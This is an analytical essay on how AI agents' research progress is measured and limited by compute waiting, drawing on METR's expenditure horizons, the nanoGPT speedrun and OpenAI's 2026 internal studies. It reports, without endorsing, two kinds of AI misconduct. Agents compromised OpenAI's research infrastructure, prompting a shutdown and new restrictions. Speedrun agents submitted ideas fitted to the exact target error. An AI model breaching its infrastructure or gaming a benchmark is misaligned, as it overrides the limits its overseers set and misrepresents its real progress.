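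RE-Bench already has both curves, but METR says its spending figures leave out the GPUs. Adding them would change the agents' costs far more than the humans'. Eight hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200, and an H100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour adds $24, or 2%. By contrast, the PostTrainBench agent that lost almost six hours to one training job ran for 9 hours and 20 minutes and used $4.62 in model fees. At the same assumed price, its GPU would have cost $28, six times the model fees. An expenditure horizon for RE-Bench that ignored GPUs would therefore make agents look cheaper than they are.

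### The nanoGPT speedrun in dollars

METR's own test of the method used the nanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human curve, it asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled about 140 hours of work for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. They had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. This gave ten hours per 1%, but the model's estimates for the six records were well below what the contributors remembered, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

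The language model is instructed not to count the time that training takes to run, so its part of the human estimate is active time multiplied by a wage. METR also left out what the contributors paid for GPUs, because each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 across all of their records. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Together the contributors had set 25 records, so GPUs cost around $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labour if the six records they described are typical. Including the GPUs would therefore have raised the human cost by roughly 8%, which is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

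For agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time over five days, and had continuous access to 32 H100s. METR thinks this set-up was wasteful. In an earlier version, agents had eight GPUs and less ability to run jobs in parallel. The larger set-up reduced the waiting between experiments, and agents spent money on model use about twice as fast. The reduction in waiting isn't obvious from a chart with dollars on its axis.

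Six models started from record 78, a version of the code from March 2026 that trained in about 86 seconds. METR re-ran their solutions many times to rule out lucky scores. After these checks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

METR puts the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so it concluded that agents working alone had contributed little. That was true of the models it tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that these did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Even newer models have come out since, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging what agents can do now.

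The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include in the project. Many of the rest were too closely fitted to the exact target error, such as freezing part of the model once its error was very close to that target. An expenditure horizon counts the gains from such ideas in full unless somebody reviews them.

The horizon also depends heavily on the human estimate. METR recalculated it for three assumptions about what people charge, in effect, for a 1% speed-up:

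| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead by $40 in the top row, which could easily be noise. The reversal is possible because the two curves have different shapes. When human work is cheap, the horizon depends on whether an agent finds something useful for the first hundred dollars or so. When human work is expensive, the total improvement matters more.

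### What a slow but cheap job costs

A change in GPU prices can have no effect on the expenditure horizon or a very large one. Suppose an agent makes the training code 1.2% faster in one step and then finds nothing more, and a person would need $3,000 for the same gain. The agent's horizon is $3,000 whether it spent $500 or $2,500, so cheaper GPUs that cut its bill from $2,500 to $500 wouldn't change the horizon. But if its bill were $3,500, the person would be ahead at every budget and the horizon would fall to zero. METR's own curves rise quickly and then flatten, so it expects a less wasteful set-up to change the horizons only a little.

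Cost saving, another measure in Cunningham's survey, does depend on how much the agent spends. It is the most that someone can save by using the agent instead of paying a person to get the same score. In the example, the saving is $2,500 if the agent spends $500, and $500 if the agent spends $2,500.

Neither measure captures how long a task takes from start to finish. At $3 per GPU hour, a week-long job on one GPU costs $504, the same as a one-hour job on 168 GPUs. But a researcher running the one-hour job could learn from the result and run dozens more before the week-long job finished. If we measure difficulty in dollars, a slow job on cheap hardware counts as easy and a fast job that fills a data centre counts as hard.

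The problems that suit the method also tend to be quick. METR wants problems on which progress is cheap to verify, since otherwise it can't afford to draw the curves. Its example of a poor fit is developing new methods for training frontier models, whose value may be unclear until a company has spent millions of dollars on a run. A training run in the nanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes. METR suggests in a footnote that the same approach could produce a "calendar time" horizon, but testers would then have to convert time into dollars or fix the budget for everything else.

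The definition also gives no finite number if an agent does at least as well as people at every budget, because there is then no crossing point. This may already be happening on some problems, since models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks in METR's November results. Cunningham's survey offers a simpler ratio that still works in that case. It divides what a person costs for a given score by what the agent costs.

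### One task in hours and dollars

Measuring the invented task of one hour's coding, a six-hour training run and one hour's analysis gives a different answer in each of these units. Suppose people cost $150 an hour, GPUs cost $3 an hour, and the training run uses eight GPUs. Two agents can each do the coding and analysis in 30 minutes for $10 in model fees, plus 30 minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking. Agent A trains on eight GPUs, as the person would. Agent B trains on one GPU for 40 hours, which uses slightly less GPU time in total because no time is lost to communication between GPUs. The person and both agents get the same result.

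| | Person alone | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 8 hours | 7 hours | 41 hours |
| Active human time | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost without GPUs | $300 | $85 | $85 |
| Cost with GPUs | $444 | $229 | $205 |

Agent A is nearly six times as fast as agent B by wall-clock time, but the two take the same amount of active human time and cost the same if GPUs are excluded. With GPUs included, agent B costs $24 less but delivers the result 34 hours later. Agent A is therefore the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about 70 cents for each hour saved.

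Agent A's advantage over the person also depends on the measure. The agent is 1.1 times as fast by wall-clock time, needs a quarter of the human work, and costs about half as much. If testers included GPUs in the agent's cost but not the person's, as METR did for nanoGPT, they would compare $229 for the agent with $300 for the person and find a much smaller cost advantage. Leaving them out made little difference for nanoGPT because the contributors used so few GPUs, but here GPUs make up a third of the cost of the person's work.

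The person's cost of $444 also assumes that she is paid for only two hours. That is reasonable if she spends the six hours of training on another project. If she has nothing else to do and her employer pays her for the full day, the same result costs $1,344, nearly six times as much as with agent A. Even when measuring in money, whoever draws the human curve therefore has to choose between active and elapsed time when deciding which hours to multiply by the wage.

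An expenditure horizon for this task would be the same for both agents, despite their difference in speed. Suppose neither agent can improve on its first result, while a person gets a better one from a second experiment, after spending $888. Both agents then match or beat her up to $888, so both have an $888 horizon, although one takes almost two days and the other finishes by the evening.

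## From a horizon in hours to the speed of an experiment cycle

Neither a time horizon nor an expenditure horizon measures how long an agent takes, yet forecasters use time horizons to predict how fast AI research will go. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) tentatively make such a prediction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their coauthors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group extends METR's trend since 2024 and finds that by mid-2028 agents would complete tasks that take an expert several months, which is as long as many AI research projects take.

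The argument that research speeds up as agents' time horizon *h* grows has two premises: agents can do tasks of *h* hours, and research consists of such tasks.

### From tasks to projects

The premise about tasks is well supported for work that a program can check, as long as one allows for failures. Failures add more time when experiments are slow. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. The second attempt adds only ten minutes for a ten-minute job, but most of a working day for a six-hour run.

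It is less clear that research consists of such tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and choosing ideas. Engineering may still be a large part of the job. When Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, six predicted that an AI able to implement and debug experiments on its own would automate a substantial fraction of their work hours. But work hours are active human time, so automating all of them in the invented task from the first section would save only two hours out of eight.

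Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires an assumption about what happens between the tasks. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A longer horizon mainly raises the share of tasks AI performs. In the invented task, an agent that reliably does one-hour tasks can already do all the work before and after the training run. An agent with a 100-hour horizon might run many cycles without help, or choose better experiments, but each training run would still take six hours.

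### The arithmetic of a fixed wait

Suppose compute waiting takes up a share *w* of the experiment cycle, and agents do everything else *s* times faster. A cycle that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *w*)/*s* for the work plus *w* for the wait, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *w*)/*s* + *w*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science in general. In the paper's example, doing 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole only about 65% faster.

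| Share of waiting, *w* | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Upper limit, 1/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When waiting on compute takes up 80% of an experiment cycle (*w* = 0.8), agents that work 100 times as fast as people make the cycle about 1.25 times as fast, compared with 1.11 times for agents that work only twice as fast. Waiting also takes up a larger share of the cycle as everything else speeds up. If it starts at half and the rest gets ten times faster, it grows to 91%. Research can therefore go ten times faster only if *w* starts below 0.1 or the wait itself shrinks.

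### How much of the cycle is waiting

There seems to be no published measurement of *w* for human researchers at AI companies, although the companies have begun to release data on how much AI speeds them up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, and that outside groups build software for this.

Data on jobs are easier to find. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) analyses one shared computing cluster, where machine learning jobs averaged 1.84 hours in the queue and 2.71 hours running. The queue made up 40% of the average time from submission to finish. But the median job queued for 11 seconds and ran for six and a half minutes, so most jobs barely interrupted anyone, and a minority of long ones accounted for most of the hours. These figures don't show what people did while their jobs queued and ran.

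Jobs are longer in some industrial research. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that improve large recommendation systems, reports jobs on 64 GPUs with a median length of 3.54 hours. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) breaks down a typical cycle for one agent on a shared cluster. The agent edited the code in under a minute and submitted the job in seconds. The job then waited in a queue, often the longest part of the cycle, and trained for anywhere from minutes to days. The agent read the result in a few seconds.

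*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of waiting. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours and eight GPUs each to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to do well on six kinds of task. The agents spent 87% of the time waiting on jobs and about 9% working. A typical turn of agent work lasted four seconds, while a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. The 87% is within the wide range that *VibeTraining-Bench* found for waiting and grading.

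The value 0.87 does not belong in the formula, because *w* is the share of time spent waiting before agents speed anything up. Each agent worked for about nine hours. Suppose a person would have needed ten times as long, or 94 hours. If none of the extra work could overlap with the jobs, the project would have taken a person 188 hours instead of the agents' 104, making the agents 1.8 times as fast. If all of it could overlap, a person who never slept would also have finished in 104 hours, and the agents' faster work would have saved no time. So even a complete log of an agent's time leaves the speed-up uncertain unless it also shows which work had to wait for which result.

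### Running experiments in parallel and choosing them better

Agents can already do a good deal to reduce the time lost to waiting. Zhou and colleagues built their system so that agents could run several experiments at once. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1%. The best resulting model scored 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. It also matched that version on a set of tests that the agents didn't know about. This is strong evidence that agents can do research over several days when feedback takes hours.

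Even with parallel jobs, the training stages had to run in order. The agents fine-tuned the model, applied reinforcement learning to the result, averaged the weights of several such models and then trained on the merged model's own best answers. Each stage started from a model an earlier stage had produced, so more GPUs would mainly have allowed more attempts at each stage.

It is also unclear how varied the extra attempts would have been. All four agents built on the same public dataset within the first hour, and Zhou and colleagues consider this lack of variety the clearest limit they observed. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises the same concern about large numbers of copies of one model. Copies are easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, logs and context at once, but they also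 tend to share biases.

Choosing experiments well can save more time than running many. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs at their original pace, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had four GPUs and had to decide which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model's weights during training) met a stated rule. It let all 50 available training runs finish and answered correctly after 19 hours. A careful schedule takes four hours, because the first half hour of training is enough to rule out eight of the nine optimizers.

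The GPUs were busy for 93% of those 19 hours, so a run can have high utilisation and still involve a lot of avoidable waiting. Across eight models, the GPUs spent 52% of their time on work the answer needed, 22% on work it didn't need, and 26% idle. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues got better results with a scaffold that makes the agent plan first, including which early results would make other jobs unnecessary, and then uses ordinary code to start and stop the jobs. The scaffold removed over 80% of the extra time across five models.

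These figures don't show how much time agents waste in research generally. Pakhomov and colleagues screened 28 realistic research requests, dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them, and kept nine on which the waste persisted. Still, the results make it hard to argue that agents already keep their waiting close to the minimum.

Another of their tasks shows how the limit depends on the question. The agent has to fill in a table of 40 evaluations, one of which takes 8.1 hours. This takes a little over nine hours with four GPUs, and would still take 8.1 hours with ten times as many. But if the agent only needs to find out which methods stay within two points of a baseline, it can skip the 8.1-hour evaluation, because the method tested there fails a different evaluation that takes 22 minutes. It can then answer the question in 4.7 hours with four GPUs.

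### Fewer bugs, faster jobs and smaller experiments

Agents could also check code and data more thoroughly before an expensive run. This would probably save little time on bugs that crash a program. On the 2024 cluster, about 85% of the machine learning jobs that failed did so within six minutes, and only 26 of the 500 jobs in Zhou and colleagues' project failed. The mistakes that waste the most time are in runs that finish normally but tested the wrong thing. Agents don't reliably catch these yet. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' project checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

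Making jobs faster has a large effect when *w* is high. If jobs run *j* times faster, the formula becomes 1/((1 − *w*)/*s* + *w*/*j*). At *w* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, doubling the speed of jobs raises the speed-up from 1.2 to 2.4, far more than any further increase in the speed of the agent's own work could. Some of the possible savings are easy to identify. In Zhou and colleagues' project, GPUs spent 155 hours almost idle while a training step waited for its longest answer, and jobs took about 90 GPU hours to start up. Together these were about 7% of the available GPU time, so larger savings would have to come from better training methods or faster chips.

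Smaller experiments can shorten the wait further, as Karpathy's five-minute training runs did, but their results may not hold for large models because some methods work only at large scale.

### Waiting that more hardware cannot remove

More GPUs help with some waits and do nothing for others.

| Reason for the wait | Effect of more GPUs | Effect of better code or planning |
|---|---|---|
| The job is in a queue | Shortens the wait | Shortens it, if researchers skip unneeded jobs |
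| Many separate runs have to finish | Shortens the wait to the length of the longest run | Shortens it, if researchers stop hopeless runs early |
| Jobs start slowly or leave GPUs idle | Little or none | Shortens the wait |
| One long training run has to finish | Shortens it up to a point | Shortens it, if the run needs fewer or quicker steps |

A long training run is the hardest case, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. GPUs can share the work within a step, but they can't start the thousandth step until the 999th is finished. Trammell calls this serial depth. Extra compute adds streams of experiments, but only advances such as faster-running chips make each stream shorter.

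Training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. If a company prepares for one month and trains for three, preparing ten times as fast shortens the total from four months to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a lab that instantly understood a competitor's new model would need a training run of, say, three months to reproduce it.

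Faster progress could shorten these runs by making long ones less worthwhile. A company that starts training now has to use today's chips and methods until the run ends, while one that waits can start with better ones. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, the run that achieves the most by a given date lasts 1/ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware at a given price improves 1.35-fold, so *g* is about 4 and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. If AI raised the improvement in algorithms to tenfold a year, the same formula would give 4.6 months, so the wait would shrink much more slowly than the pace of research grew.

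Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did within days. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid long training runs, but think it is unclear how much improvement it can produce.

A minimum wait between generations of AI would limit how fast progress can become. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last and takes half as long, starting at 12 months, then six, then three. Without a minimum, the total time would never exceed two years, however many generations there were. If no generation could take less than three months, AI would keep doubling every three months once it reached that point, which is still extremely fast, but the pace would stop increasing.

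### What five AI researchers expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, all as skilled as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much thinking, while compute for experiments grew only at its recent rate.

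Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously. Forethought summarises their estimates as progress two to 20 times as fast, but the individual answers vary more widely.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Experiments, if they never had bugs | Experiments, if better designed | Experiments, if as small as possible |
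|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over three years | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 over five years | 1.5–2 | Less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps much more | 20 over 60 years | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over three years | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over three years | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Under Amdahl's law with *s* = 30, the first researcher's project estimate of 1.5 corresponds to about 66% of the project being unavoidable waiting, and the fourth researcher's estimate of 10 corresponds to about 7%. The conversion is rough because the researchers also allowed for better decisions and for many copies working at once, but it suggests that they had very different amounts of waiting in mind.

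Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of research each researcher does. According to the interviews, most of the time in small experiments goes to coding, so faster coding would help a lot. Large experiments lose little time to bugs because researchers usually test the code at a smaller scale first. Reinforcement learning has more bugs than most areas and would gain more from removing them. The fourth researcher expected the effect to fade, from tenfold over the next three years' worth of progress to about threefold over ten years' worth, while the fifth expected it to grow.

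Five people from Forethought's own network aren't enough to settle the question, and Forethought expects them to be most representative of researchers who think AI progress will be fairly quick. They also answered before agents could do much research. But their reasons for expecting a limit don't depend on how capable agents are, since the scenario assumed the AI copies had the same skills as their human colleagues.

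### Whether compute would limit AI-driven progress

The interviews bear on a wider debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, without a large increase in compute.

The best argument for a limit is that ideas need testing, and the tests may have to grow with the models. Epoch AI says that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. A better algorithm makes each experiment cheaper, but also lets the company train a stronger model with the same budget. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as that model's training run, the company can afford no more of them than before. Epoch AI also doubts that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference through efficiency, which suggests that talent only partly replaces compute.

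However, companies could get much more out of the compute they have. In Pakhomov and colleagues' tasks, agents working without help used only about half of their GPU time productively. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them predict more. Chan, Winter and colleagues also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times slower, so it would be odd if making them faster had little effect.

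That comparison is weaker than it looks because, when the wait is fixed, slowing researchers down changes the cycle time by a larger factor than speeding them up by the same amount. At *w* = 0.5, researchers who work ten times more slowly take 5.5 times as long per cycle, while researchers who work ten times faster speed up the cycle by a factor of only 1.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They combine compute *K* and labour *L* into an amount of effective research effort:

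*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. When σ = 0.5 and compute is fixed at 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ in place of *w*.

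| Elasticity, σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The table holds compute fixed and sets γ to 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall at opposite ends of it. They get 2.58 using total research compute and −0.10 using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

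The data, 27 yearly observations of four companies up to 2024, are too limited to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI. This assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. It also fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that experiments take up most compute spending. Chan, Winter and colleagues reasonably call the evidence on compute mixed.

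Agents also need GPUs to run, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute that runs AI models and the compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks. In Zhou and colleagues' project, at least, experiments were by far the larger expense, and running the agents made up only 9% of the cost.

Even with plentiful compute, long training runs could limit how fast AI progresses. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates which imply that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. This calculation leaves out bottlenecks such as long training runs, and the researchers write that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun,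 to increasingly large groups of agents and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. Because speedrun training runs take only minutes, testers would need to repeat the experiment with a slower problem to learn how much long runs matter.

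## What AI companies' own data show about real research tasks

AI companies give their agents real research tasks every day, including some built around jobs that run for hours. In 2026 OpenAI published two studies of this work in its own research organisation, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. Both sort tasks by the time a person would need, as METR does, but researchers wanted these tasks done for their own sake.

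### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task alone

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the main results of the November study. The results cover tasks that researchers delegated to agents and that the agents finished without intervention.

| Estimated human time | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
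| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

In OpenAI's September study, an agentic classifier (an AI agent that sorts work sessions) judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take, as a stand-in for difficulty. It included only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. The Rundown AI notes that leaving out the uncertain ones limits how broadly the success rates apply.

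It is unclear whether the estimated human time includes time spent waiting for jobs. OpenAI doesn't mention job time in the September study. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the November bands as based on estimated human effort. The word "effort" suggests active time, but one word in a news report is weak evidence. The first section's invented task, with two hours of work around a six-hour training run, would be at the bottom of the shorter band if only the work counts and at the top of the longer band if the run counts too.

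People also mistake these bands for agents' running times. Fortune (2026) wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but that is how long a person would need.

Finishing unaided is a strict standard. In the September study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If exactly half still did in October, agents would have finished about 70% of these tasks with or without help, twice the 35% they finished alone. An intervention could be a one-line correction or help with the hardest part, so it's hard to know how much of that 70% to credit to the agents.

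An agent that needs help may also have to wait for a person. If it gets stuck at 2 a.m., it may do nothing until the researcher arrives at 9 a.m., even if every GPU is free.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because a month later, agents working alone still failed to finish about two in three tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

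### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

Success rates varied more by type of work than between the two time bands. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second result as a 75% failure rate.

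Monitoring a training run is mostly waiting, and noticing if a machine fails or the model stops improving. The 79% is therefore fairly good evidence that agents can cope with long jobs, although watching a run takes much less judgement than deciding which run to start. Agents did far worse at writing serving code, even though tests of that code usually finish much sooner than a long training run, so slow feedback can't be the main reason for their failures there.

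Agents that monitor runs can also remove a common delay, the time between a run ending and someone starting to analyze the results. In the calendar example from the first section, the training job ended at 4:00 a.m. and the researcher finished her analysis at 10:00 a.m. An agent watching the job overnight, and working four times as fast as she does, would have finished the analysis by 4:15 a.m. The 12 hours in the queue and the six-hour run would have stayed the same.

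How OpenAI counts time matters a lot for monitoring tasks. Watching a six-hour run may involve only a few minutes of work. The task belongs in the longer band if all six hours count as human time, but in neither band if only those minutes count.

More monitoring work could also have raised the average success rate. OpenAI found that agents' work on monitoring runs grew notably between January and August. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band and a constant 13% of the band's other tasks. If monitoring went from none of the band's tasks to a third of them, the band's success rate would rise from 13% to 35%. Such a large shift seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gain.

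### What an agent workday counts

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. Before June, total agent running time in its research organisation was below total human labour. In mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

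eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The total includes agents running in parallel and the subagents they start. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that running time isn't a measure of discoveries or successful experiments, so the figure doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast.

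OpenAI doesn't say in the September study whether an agent counts as running while it waits for a job, and the difference could be large. In Zhou and colleagues' project, each agent spent 104 hours on the task but worked for only about nine. That is 13 agent workdays if waiting counts and about 1.2 if it doesn't. Subagents could inflate the total further, because when an agent waits for a subagent that is waiting for a training run, the same hours might be counted twice.

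OpenAI's spending suggests that its agents don't spend most of their time waiting. A waiting agent costs almost nothing. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Dividing by the average running time gives about $24 per agent-hour in August and $53 in October. By comparison, the PostTrainBench agent that waited nearly six hours for one training job cost about 50 cents an hour.

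This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, and the newer models may cost more per token. But spending per hour more than doubled, when it should have fallen if the growth in running time had come mainly from waiting.

The November study also includes a survey of 101 people. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team in return for using frontier agents for three months. That implies six people with agents are worth about as much to them as ten without, or 1.7 times as much per person. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but 1.7 is probably closer to the real gain than 5.7.

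### More experiments and more compute

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. More compute shortens queues and lets people run more jobs at once, so the count would probably have risen even without agents.

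More experiments don't necessarily mean shorter experiment cycles. Starting ten runs together raises the count tenfold, but no result arrives any sooner.

The count can also rise because experiments get smaller. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. Its use of compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, yet experiments per person reached a record in August. People may have switched to smaller runs or to other kinds of experiment.

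OpenAI's account of these restrictions also contains some evidence that compute is scarce. On 7 August it tightened security for its Astra models, and over the next week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads, and that total use fell by about 2%.

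So researchers found other uses for nearly all of the freed GPUs within a week. This fits the backlog of experiments that one Forethought interviewee described. But the replacement experiments may have been less valuable, since researchers may run less important jobs when GPUs are available. OpenAI thinks compute may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

### Why METR's horizons are so much longer than the companies' figures

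In METR's November tests, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Naam argues that this kind of gap makes forecasts based on METR's trend badly misleading.

Naam compared task lengths at 80% success. His METR-style horizons were estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured directly. For the same models, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also calculated ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Finally, he compared a 26.7-hour estimate for the most capable models with the internal figures and got ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

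OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to the two time bands, treating tasks as 2.8 hours long in one band and 5.7 hours in the other (the geometric midpoints).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But it is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put it anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes.

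The gap is much smaller at 50% success, where METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. In this fit, the 80% horizon does barely change between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's November results. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. A forecast of when agents can work unsupervised should give a lot of weight to the 80% figure, but the 50% figure is better supported by the data here.

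One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. This matters little for the 33-fold ratio, because METR's tests give a similar result. With a β of 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of just under seven hours, which is close to 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the gap in a comparison with the most capable models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's data with estimates for matching models. Anthropic's agents may still do better on its own research. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this.

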